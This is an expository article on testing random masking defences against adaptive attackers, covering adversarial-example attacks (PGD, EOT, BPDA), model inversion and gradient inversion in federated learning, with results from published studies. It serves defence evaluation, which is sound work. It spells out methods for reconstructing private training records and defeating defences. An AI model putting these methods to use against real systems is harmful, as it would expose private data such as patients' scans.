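# Adaptive attacks on masking defences: testing random and changing masks against an attacker who knows them

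## Masking defences and the attacks they are meant to stop

A masking defence protects a machine-learning system by hiding part of the information that passes through it, usually at random. The hidden part may be a patch of a photograph, some of the internal signals of a neural network, or some of the numbers that one computer sends another during training. Researchers have proposed such defences against two kinds of attack. In a privacy attack, the attacker uses a trained model, or the messages that computers exchange while training it, to reconstruct private photographs or records from the training data. In a manipulation attack, the attacker alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misclassifies it. Masks are attractive against both because they are easy to add and networks often still work well when some information is missing. They may not stop an attacker who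 knows about them, and testing whether they do requires understanding how the attacks work.

### The attacks as optimisation problems

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and usually written $\theta$. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the weights, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$ with step size $\eta$, until the loss stops falling. A white-box attacker, who has the weights and can compute gradients through the model, can use the same procedure to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed.

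Adversarial examples are the simplest case. The attacker starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and looks for the most damaging change within a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted small changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Often $\mathcal{S}$ is a box in which no pixel may change by more than some $\epsilon$, for instance 8 brightness levels out of 256. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

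$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Each pixel moves by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back into the box if the step took it outside. For each of several test images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and reached a similar loss every time. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Unlike a defence with changing masks, the networks in that experiment always gave the same output for the same input.

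Testers search for the worst change because random changes are likely to miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) show in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

In model inversion the attacker has no image to start from. Given a face-recognition model and the label of one person in it, the attacker wants a picture of that person. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, state the goal as finding the image that the target model $T_\theta$ considers most likely to carry the label:

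$$\max_x \mathcal{P}(y; x, T_\theta).$$

Adjusting raw pixels to this end works badly on deep networks. As Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, point out, the search drifts to images that score highly and look like nothing at all. The way round this came from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, who searched through a generator instead. They trained two networks on public faces: a generator $G$, which turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a face, and a discriminator $D$, which scores how real a picture looks. The attack then adjusts $z$ and leaves the pixels to the generator:

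$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C(G(z)).$$

Here $C(G(z))$ is the probability that the target model assigns to the person whose face the attacker wants to reconstruct. The first term keeps the face realistic, the second makes it resemble the right person, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starts and kept the result with the best identity score. The public and private photographs had no people in common, so any detail specific to a person had to come from the model. Against a face recogniser, the method raised identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. It typically produces a likeness of the person rather than a copy of any one training photograph.

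Gradient inversion goes after particular records. In federated learning several participants, say hospitals, train one model together; each keeps its patients' data at home and sends out only the gradient it computed on them. People long took this to be safe. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed otherwise. The attacker, who may be the server that collects the gradients, knows the current weights $W$ and receives a gradient $\nabla W$. The attacker makes up a random image $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient that they would have produced, and adjusts both until the two gradients match:

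$$x'^*, y'^* = \arg\min_{x', y'} \left\| \frac{\partial \ell(F(x', W), y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\|^2,$$

where $F$ is the network and $\ell$ its loss. Minimising this means differentiating a gradient, so the network has to be smooth enough to differentiate twice, and Zhu and colleagues modified theirs to make it so. They recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word.

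*A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) reports that the original attack could handle at most eight images at a time. Later versions usually work out the label first, compare the gradients' directions instead of the distance between them, and penalise noisy-looking images. How dangerous these attacks are in practice is disputed. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error with a term that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image size, under a convexity assumption that neural networks do not generally satisfy. They judged gradient matching the most practical kind of gradient inversion because it needs no outside help, but found that it performed poorly in realistic training, where participants take several training steps before sending an update. *A Unified Control Framework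 for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes in its review that attacks have meanwhile extended to larger batches, leakage that builds up over many rounds, and text.

In each case the attacker needs a useful gradient to guide the search. A defence can therefore make an attack fail either by removing what the attacker is looking for or by leaving it in place and disrupting the search. Both failures look the same in a table of results, so much of evaluating a defence is working out which one occurred.

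### Where a mask can act

Masks can go in at five points, and the point matters a good deal for what an attacker can do about them.

- On training images only. The developer of a face recogniser covers a square of each photograph with a flat colour, at a new size and position each time the photograph comes round. Once the model is in use, pictures go in whole. This is random erasing, which Tran and colleagues proposed as a defence against model inversion.
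- On every input at prediction time. A photograph of a road sign arrives; the system deletes a scattering of its pixels, fills the holes by smoothing, and only then classifies it. One of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked worked like this.
- On activations while a participant computes a gradient. Activations are the values that one layer of a network passes to the next. A hospital switches off a random half of them in one layer (engineers call this dropout), runs a scan through the thinned network and sends the gradient that results.
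- On the gradient itself. The hospital computes the full gradient, keeps the largest entries, sets the rest to zero and sends what is left. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a different protection for gradients, also covers Soteria, a defence that amounts to a mask on the gradient of a single layer.
- On the data before release. A research group publishes street photographs with every face pixelated.

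In the last case, the attacker keeps the masked picture and can use it. Zhang and colleagues' generator can take a blurred or partly covered photograph as an extra input and fill in the rest to fit the identity.

A mask is static if it stays the same and dynamic if the system draws it afresh each time. The pixelated face is static, since every copy of the file hides the same thing. Random erasing is dynamic: no single training image shows the whole face, but over many rounds each part of it appears in some version. Deleting random pixels at prediction time is also dynamic, and the attacker can see this because submitting the same image twice gives two different gradients. Dropout in federated learning is dynamic for the hospital, which draws a new mask at every step, but effectively static for someone who has intercepted one gradient, because that gradient came from a single draw.

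Keeping only the largest gradient entries is slightly unusual among masking defences because the gradient determines which entries are kept, with no randomness involved.

Zhou and colleagues include masking and dropout among their principles for defending against model inversion, but warn that neither guarantees privacy by itself. Defences that rely on them therefore need to be tested.

### What the attacker may know

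The rule for such tests comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning defences. They accept that a defender may keep something secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

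In a masking defence, the counterpart of the key is the realised mask, the particular pixels or activations hidden on one occasion. The masking distribution, the rule that generates the masks, is part of the design, so a test has to treat it as public. An attacker may know that each input loses a random fifth of its pixels without knowing which fifth. A mask drawn afresh for each query is easy to replace and hard to extract, because the next query uses a new one. If the system instead adds one fixed random vector to every output, an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, as Carlini and colleagues observe. A static mask on the input has much the same weakness, because anyone with enough queries can change one pixel at a time and note which changes have no effect.

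Real attackers often don't know which defence they face, which makes their attacks harder. But a design is hard to keep secret and harder to replace once it is known, and a defence that works only against uninformed attackers fails without warning when they learn how it works.

A defence that stops an uninformed attacker may fail against one who knows about it, as gradient pruning did. Zhu and colleagues set the small entries of the shared gradient to zero, and their attack failed once more than 20% of the entries were pruned. They called pruning the most effective defence available without changing the training set-up, but their attack did not account for it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, later trained a network on auxiliary data to reconstruct inputs from gradients. It broke the existing defences, including gradient compression, on both images and text. This was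 an adaptive attack, meaning one built for the defence under test with full knowledge of how it works.

### Obfuscated gradients

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a study by Athalye and colleagues of nine defences against adversarial examples from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand a white-box attacker, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the study called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design denied the attacker a usable gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. Using tailored attacks that stayed within the limits set in each defence's original paper, Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. The two defences that withstood attack both used adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples.

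An older and broader name for the effect is gradient masking, which is confusing here because the term has nothing to do with masks. A defence that hides pixels may or may not cause gradient masking, and many defences without masks cause it too.

Athalye and colleagues described three kinds of obfuscated gradient and a remedy for each. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel to a string of ones and zeros. They replaced that step with a smooth substitute when computing derivatives. Stochastic gradients come from randomness while the model is in use, which makes the gradient from one random draw a poor guide to the average over all of them. They therefore averaged over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds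 its own output back through a network many times, so that the gradient grows or shrinks until it is useless. For these, they rewrote the search in terms of other variables.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained digit classifiers with a standard privacy method that clips gradients and adds noise to them during training. At some settings, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%, which is easy to mistake for robustness. They traced this plateau to gradient masking, and it did not appear on a second network architecture.

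Random masks at prediction time produce stochastic gradients almost by definition. The pixel-deleting defence also had shattered gradients, because its method of filling in the deleted pixels was not differentiable. If a defence uses masks only during training, the finished model is a fixed function with an exact gradient, so any randomness in an attack on it comes from the attacker.

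## Stating what the attacker knows and choosing an attack to match

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without it nobody can design an experiment that could disprove the developers' claims.

The usual terms for what an attacker knows are too coarse for masking defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, the current official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attackers into white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or no knowledge, though perhaps the ability to send queries) and grey-box (anything in between). Its white-box attacker also knows which protections the developers have added, but the definition doesn't specify whether the attacker has the mask.

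Athalye and colleagues replaced the threat-model labels with a list of what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, query access and the randomness. They listed the random values separately from the distribution that produces them. In their study of the ICLR defences, the attacker had everything on the list except the random values.

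### Five levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples against three attackers. One was unaware of the detector, one knew its type and how the developers had trained it, and one had the detector itself. Random masks require finer distinctions, and five levels of attacker knowledge cover most cases.

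An attacker who is unaware of the defence runs a standard attack with standard settings. If the attack works, the defence also fails against better-informed attackers, who could do the same. If it fails, the tester has learned very little. For example, one detector in Carlini and Wagner's study caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered digits, but an attacker who could compute gradients through the detector succeeded every time, with image changes only about 10% larger. Carlini and colleagues call the unaware attacker a bare minimum for testing. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making clear that they included this attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it.

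An attacker may know that the system uses masks but not how large or how frequent they are. This attacker can guess a masking distribution, train a substitute model with it, attack the substitute and try the resulting inputs on the real system. Carlini and Wagner's middle attacker did much the same, with a substitute trained on separate data of similar size and quality. They considered this test informative only if the unaware attack had failed and the fully informed one had succeeded, because otherwise those two results already show whether the middle attacker would succeed. If the attack works, keeping the distribution secret does not protect the system, but if it fails, the attacker may only have guessed the distribution badly.

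Knowing the masking distribution lets the attacker draw as many sample masks as needed. If $f_m(x)$ is the model's output with mask $m$ in place, the attacker can estimate the gradient of the average loss from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_m\left[L(f_m(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{m_i}(x), y).$$

This is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a standard technique for models with random components. By Kerckhoffs's rule, any test should assume this level of attacker knowledge by default. If the attack succeeds, it breaks the defence in the sense its developers normally intend. If it fails, that is real evidence for the defence, provided that the attack made good use of the distribution.

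One defence in Athalye and colleagues' study rescaled each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random. Its developers' strongest attack targeted a small, fixed set of these patterns and left the model 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled patterns from the whole distribution throughout their attack, and accuracy fell to zero. An attacker who knew the distribution could have used either attack, but the earlier one was fitted to only a few draws from it.

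An attacker who knows the realised mask faces no randomness, because $f_m$ is an ordinary function with an exact gradient. Outsiders rarely have this knowledge. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only within the threat model that the developers stated, so a success does not refute developers who said from the start that the mask would stay secret. The test is still useful for diagnosis. If the attack succeeds with the mask and fails without it, the protection comes from the mask's secrecy. If the attack fails even with the mask, either the mask removed the information or the attack has a fault. For randomised classifiers, Carlini and colleagues suspect a fault in the attack. They advise fixing the randomness at one value, repairing the attack until it works, and then restoring the randomness gradually to check that the success rate falls. Researchers have run a similar comparison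 in federated learning by giving the attacker the true dropout masks.

Finally, an attacker who knows only the distribution of masks may be able to infer the realised mask from what the system releases. The attacker could then compute, perhaps with some error, whatever someone holding the true mask could. If the inference succeeds, the mask was not really secret, and results obtained with the true mask are relevant to real attackers. If it fails, that is evidence only against that method of inference, and averaging over masks may still work.

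An attacker who knows the mask exactly can still fail. In k-Winners-Take-All, one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, each layer keeps its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The input and the weights determine the mask, so a white-box attacker can always compute it. But a tiny change to the input switches many activations on or off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the network behaves nearby.

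### Which attack to run first

The choice of attack depends on when the system draws its masks and whether a mask affected the thing that the attacker holds.

If the deployed model draws a fresh mask for each input, the attacker has to build the image before the model draws its mask. Recovering an old mask doesn't help, so the attacker should average over the distribution of masks. When the target is a gradient that someone has already sent, the attacker should instead try to recover the mask used to produce it, because averaging would include thousands of masks that were not used.

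If the developers used masks only during training, the deployed model applies none, so the first attack to try is an ordinary one tuned to that model. An attacker who masks the candidate images anyway optimises something other than the model's real output, and this made the attack weaker against random erasing.

| Where the mask acts | What is secret | What the attacker can observe | Attack to run first |
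|---|---|---|---|
| Every input at prediction time, new mask each time | The mask for the next query | Weights, masking distribution, outputs for many queries | Average over sampled masks |
| Every input at prediction time, same mask each time | The mask, until someone extracts it | Which pixels affect the output | Recover the mask by queries, then attack with it fixed |
| Activations, while a participant computes a gradient | The mask used for that gradient | Weights and the gradient sent | Recover the mask and the input together |
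| The shared gradient itself | The values of the hidden entries | The remaining entries and the zeros | Read off the mask and match the remaining entries |
| Published data | The content under the mask | The visible part and usually the mask's outline | Keep the visible part and reconstruct the rest |
| Training images only | The masks drawn during training | The finished model, which uses no mask | Ordinary attack without masks, tuned to the model |

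In the two rows on shared gradients and published data, the attacker can usually see where the mask is, so the defence works only if the missing content is hard to reconstruct.

The last column is only a starting point. Developers had already tried some adaptive evaluation on almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues used consistently simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the full defence, and added complications only when that failed. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, similarly found that developers of model inversion defences often test a new defence with one fixed attack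 at its published settings, even if the defence changes the gradients for which those settings were chosen.

A usable threat model for a masking defence can be short. In one for dropout in federated learning, the attacker might be the server, which has the weights, the code and one gradient per round from each hospital. The server knows that each hospital switches off a random half of the activations in one layer, but not which half, and it wants a recognisable copy of a patient's scan. The threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds rather than one.

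### A gradient with visible zeros

A small example shows why the number of possible masks can be a misleading measure of security. A hospital computes a gradient with 20 entries, none of them zero, and sets a random ten to zero before sending it. The number of masks it could have drawn is

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756.$$

An attacker who sees the gradient can identify the mask from the positions of the gradient's ten zeros. A blind guess would have about a 0.0005% chance of being right.

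This changes what the attacker should compute. Suppose every entry of the true gradient is $+1$ or $-1$, and the mask sets ten of them to zero. The attacker scores a candidate image by adding up the squared differences between its gradient and the one received, so a lower score is better. If the attacker ignores the mask, the correct image scores 10, because its gradient is off by one in each of the ten hidden entries. A wrong image whose gradient is zero in those entries and correct everywhere else scores 0, so the search moves away from the correct image.

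Averaging over the masking distribution leaves the wrong image with the better score. A freshly drawn mask disagrees with the real one in ten positions on average, so the correct image still scores 10, while the wrong one scores 5. If the attacker instead reads the mask off the zeros and compares only the ten visible entries, both images score 0. This removes the wrong image's advantage but doesn't recover the ten missing numbers, so the attacker needs something else to choose between the images, such as a preference for realistic scans.

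*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) puts the general problem in terms of probability. The ideal attacker models $p(g \mid x)$, the probability of receiving the defended gradient $g$ if the private input was $x$, and combines it with a prior belief about which inputs are plausible. With a random mask, that probability is a sum over every mask that the hospital might have drawn:

$$p(g \mid x) = \sum_m p(m)\, p(g \mid x, m).$$

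In the example, the sum has 184,756 terms, and the zeros in $g$ eliminate all but one. A defence that hid its mask better would leave the attacker more terms to weigh.

Real gradients often contain zeros of their own, so the attacker can't always tell exactly which entries the hospital hid. If the gradient has 12 zeros and the attacker knows that the hospital hid exactly ten entries, there are $\binom{12}{10} = 66$ possible masks. The attacker can try them all by computer, or match only the eight nonzero entries.

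Having many possible masks may not help much, even when the masks stay hidden. Carlini and colleagues warn that an adversarial example that works on a moderate number of random draws often works on the rest.

### Granting more than a real attacker has

Testers often give the attacker information that a real one would probably lack. The reason is that an attacker can always ignore what is not useful. Let $S^*(K)$ be the highest success rate that any attack could reach with knowledge $K$. If $K'$ contains everything in $K$ and more, then

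$$S^*(K) \le S^*(K').$$

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) found that published attacks on image classifiers were hard to compare because their assumptions about what the attacker knows varied so much. In *SoK*, they used order theory, the mathematics of rankings, to compare those assumptions.

The success rate of the best attack given the true mask is therefore an upper bound on what anyone could achieve without it. But a tester measures only the success of one particular attack, which may be well below $S^*(K')$. Smith and colleagues make this point about model inversion, where measured leakage is a lower bound that depends on the strength of the attacker. A low success rate for a well-informed attacker is reassuring only if the attack was a good one. If a better-informed attack does worse than a less-informed one, the tester knows the better-informed attack was not a good one, because the inequality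 rules out that result for the best attacks.

One objection is that such attackers are unrealistic. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and call black-box attacks the most practical. In a study they describe, a commercial detector for phishing pages had marked 4,600 pages as uncertain, and 100 of these were adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. Some privacy research assumes a far more knowledgeable attacker. One attack they cite reconstructs a training record on the assumption that the attacker already has all the others. A hospital worried only about casual snooping could reject a useful defence because it fails against an attacker the hospital will never face.

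Vassilev and colleagues reply that white-box tests are meant to examine the worst case and judge defences. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because it also has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Attackers can also learn more over time by querying a model to build a working copy, which they can then use to prepare stronger attacks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey confirmed that information about the target model greatly helps an attacker, but also suggested that attacks carried over from another model may be easier than researchers had thought.

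This reply is convincing for the weights, the code and the masking distribution, but weaker for a particular mask that the system uses once and discards. Testers who give the attacker the true mask should therefore report that result alongside a separate one for an attacker who knows only the distribution. If both attacks succeed at similarly high rates, keeping the mask secret adds little. If the attack succeeds only with the true mask, the defence depends on attackers being unable to recover the mask or work around it, so the tester should try to do both.

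## Averaging over the masks when every input is masked

When a system draws a new mask for each image it classifies, an altered image has to work under most of the masks the system might draw. EOT builds such an image by raising the loss averaged over the masking distribution. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from defences against adversarial examples. Some of these defences delete pixels or activations, while others rescale the image or add noise, but the attacker faces the same problem with all of them.

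### How the averaging works

Let $p(m)$ be the probability that the system draws mask $m$. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss of the masked model $f_m$,

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[L(f_m(x), y)\right] = \sum_m p(m)\, L(f_m(x), y).$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and $p(m)$ doesn't depend on the image, so

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \sum_m p(m)\, \nabla_x L(f_m(x), y) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[\nabla_x L(f_m(x), y)\right].$$

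The gradient of the average loss is thus the average of the gradients for the individual masks, which is why a sample of masks is enough to estimate it. Combined with PGD, the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw $n$ new masks from the masking distribution.
2. For each mask, run the image through the whole defence and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, unmasked pixels.
3. Average the $n$ gradients.
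4. Take one PGD step in the direction that the average indicates.
5. Repeat $k$ times, then test the finished image on masks that the attack did not use.

An attack with $k$ steps and $n$ masks per step needs $k \times n$ gradient computations, so 1,000 steps with 30 masks each take 30,000. The error in the estimated gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many masks. The error also depends on the gradient variance, meaning how much the gradient changes from one mask to another, but not on the total number of possible masks.

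How much averaging helps depends on the model. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of the pixels and each mask keeps a given pixel with probability one half. A single mask then gives the right direction for every pixel it keeps and no direction for the rest. After ten masks, the chance that a given pixel has never been visible is 1 in 1,024. Averaging saves some steps here, but an attacker who used one mask per step would reach the same result. In a deep network, the best direction for one pixel can depend on which of its neighbours the mask hid. Two masks may then give opposite directions for the same pixel, and a step based on only one mask may undo the previous step.

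### When the repair step has no gradient

When a defence deletes pixels and then fills the holes, the filling step blocks the gradient. The deletion doesn't hinder the attacker, because it only multiplies each pixel by 0 or 1.

Athalye and colleagues call their remedy for such steps backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network: a forward pass that works out the output, and a backward pass that traces how each part of the input affected it. In BPDA the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute on the backward pass only. A repair algorithm $g$ is supposed to return something close to the original image, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

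$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The attacker repairs the image, computes how the classifier's loss would change if the repaired pixels changed, and uses the result to adjust the original pixels. This estimate is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. The real defence should stay on the forward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

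If a defence both masks and repairs the input, the attacker computes an approximate gradient for each sampled mask and averages these gradients.

### Three defences from 2018

Three of the ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues studied hide or transform something at random at prediction time.

Stochastic activation pruning is a weighted form of dropout. Each layer randomly sets some activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the others to compensate. Its developers had tested it only with a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten draws at each. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero, which made its gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell to 9% when no pixel could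 change by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 0% at 0.031. The derivation above doesn't strictly hold for this defence, because the mask probabilities depend on the activations and so on the image. This adds a term to the gradient, $\sum_m L(f_m(x), y)\, \nabla_x p(m \mid x)$, which averaging sampled gradients leaves out, but the attack worked without it.

The random resizing defence, which lost all its accuracy to EOT, resizes each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and pads the result to 331. There are 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. The developers had warned that an attack on a wide range of them might not converge. Athalye and colleagues made it converge, and they counted an altered image as a success only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

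The third is the pixel-deleting defence, which fills the holes by total variance minimisation, a search for the smoothest picture consistent with the remaining pixels. It is one of a group of image transformations that their developers had failed to break with white-box attacks. The developers thought it was particularly important that the attacker didn't know the random draws. Athalye and colleagues needed both EOT and BPDA to break this defence. With the smallest image changes the developers had considered, they reduced accuracy to 0% and made the model choose the wrong label they wanted every time.

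### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (2019) describes a more ambitious version of the same idea. The defence deletes a large share of the pixels at random, treats the image as a table of numbers with gaps, and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which assumes that a few simple patterns explain most of the table. The developers trained the classifier on ten masked and repaired versions of each training image, made with different deletion rates. At prediction time the system draws one new mask.

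ME-Net's developers had tested it against an adaptive attack, which is partly why Tramèr and colleagues chose it. The attack used BPDA with the identity function in place of the whole masking and repair procedure. It restarted from several random points but used only one mask at each step, so every step followed the gradient for a mask that the system would never use again. The developers had also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, but both did worse than the first. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that those two attacks did not suit the defence.

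They first repeated the developers' attack on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Accuracy under this attack was 35% for the standard version of ME-Net and 50% for a version with adversarial training, in line with the published results. They then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the masks had made it less robust. This is probably because the developers had generated the training examples with the weaker attack, which left the most damaging ones out of training.

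Tramèr and colleagues tried to find out why the standard version of ME-Net still had 15% accuracy under attack. The repair algorithm hardly repaired anything, and its output looked much like the masked image. In principle, this made the identity function a poor substitute for masking and repair together. But when they computed the exact gradient through the mask and approximated only the repair, the attack got slightly worse. They then attacked the classifier alone, without masks, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked images had apparently made the network itself a little harder to fool, although they left open whether a stronger attack would remove this too. A version of ME-Net with a better and much slower repair algorithm kept 13% accuracy.

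The two main attacks differed in computation as well as averaging, because using 40 masks per step takes 40 times as many gradient computations. The experiment doesn't show how well the plain attack would have done with the same amount of computation.

What the attacker averages also matters. Mixup Inference, another defence in the study, blends each image with several randomly chosen ones and averages the model's outputs. Its developers had attacked several blends separately and averaged the resulting changes to the image. This left accuracy at about 57%, not far below the 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence. If each separate attack fails, averaging their results is unlikely to produce one that succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole blending procedure at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as the model's 42.5% without the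 defence.

### Attacks that succeed without averaging

By 2020 it was common to say that EOT was necessary against random defences because it gives the correct gradient. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, checked whether it was. They took five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaging, reran the same attack code with one draw per step, and adjusted only the number of steps and their size. These are the results for the three 2018 defences:

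| Defence | Steps × draws with averaging | Attack success | Steps without averaging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations (the group that includes pixel repair) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The plain attack succeeded on 98.4% and 96.1% of images against the other two defences. So 200 gradient computations were enough to break the resizing defence, which was supposed to take an impossible amount of computation to attack.

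Gao and colleagues explain that a long attack with small steps already averages over the random draws. Each step uses a different draw and barely changes the image, so the errors from individual draws largely cancel over the run. In a simple test, they rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way and allowed the attacker 50 gradient computations. Fifty steps with one draw each did exactly as well as ten steps with five draws each.

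Averaging helps when the defence is random enough. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise of adjustable strength to ImageNet photographs and tried to make the model choose a particular wrong label. With strong noise (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale), the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged over ten draws at each, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. With half as much noise, the attack without averaging did well if it ran for long enough.

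The earlier results show that the defences fail against an attacker who averages over the masks. The defences mostly failed against simpler attackers too, although the earlier results suggested otherwise. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning a standard attack properly before trying a more elaborate one.

### Training the model to tolerate the masks

A developer can respond by making the defence more random, as in the barrage of random transforms, which combines many kinds of image distortion. But a model that wasn't trained on such distortions misclassifies ordinary images too, so developers train it on distorted images until it can classify them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection.

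In the extreme case, training succeeds so well that the model gives the same answer with every mask as with none, for every possible image. Any altered image that fools the unmasked model then also fools the masked one, so the masks give no protection.

They worked out the less extreme cases in a small example. Each data point is a single number $x$, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The best classifier checks whether $x$ is positive. The attacker may shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon$. The defence adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$ before classifying. After training on the noisy data, the classifier subtracts the mean, so it checks the sign of $x + \theta - 1$. The system can also take a majority vote over many draws of $\theta$, and with enough draws the vote gives the same answer as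 the original classifier.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack. For the undefended classifier this is $\Phi(1-\epsilon)/\Phi(1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, their formulas give the following:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share that stays correct |
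|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no extra training | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, trained on it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, trained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column matches what they proved for this setting: robustness falls as the classifier learns to tolerate the randomness, and the vote returns it to where it started. The middle column is even worse for the defence, because under attack the undefended classifier gets more points right than either version with a random shift and no vote. The defence improves the ratio only because it makes more mistakes before the attack, and the ratio excludes those points. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to the errors they introduce.

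Their experiments on real images show the same pattern. When they applied up to six of the barrage's transformations and then fine-tuned the model on transformed images, its ordinary accuracy rose above 90% and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterwards.

The theorem covers only one-dimensional data and a very simple classifier, so for deep networks the argument depends on the experiments, which tested six of the barrage's 25 transformations. The argument also doesn't apply to certified defences, which prove a guarantee by averaging over random draws. Random distortions do hinder an attacker who can't see inside the model and can send it only a few queries. But the same researchers wrote in a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*,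 that they could find no evidence that such defences work against white-box attackers.

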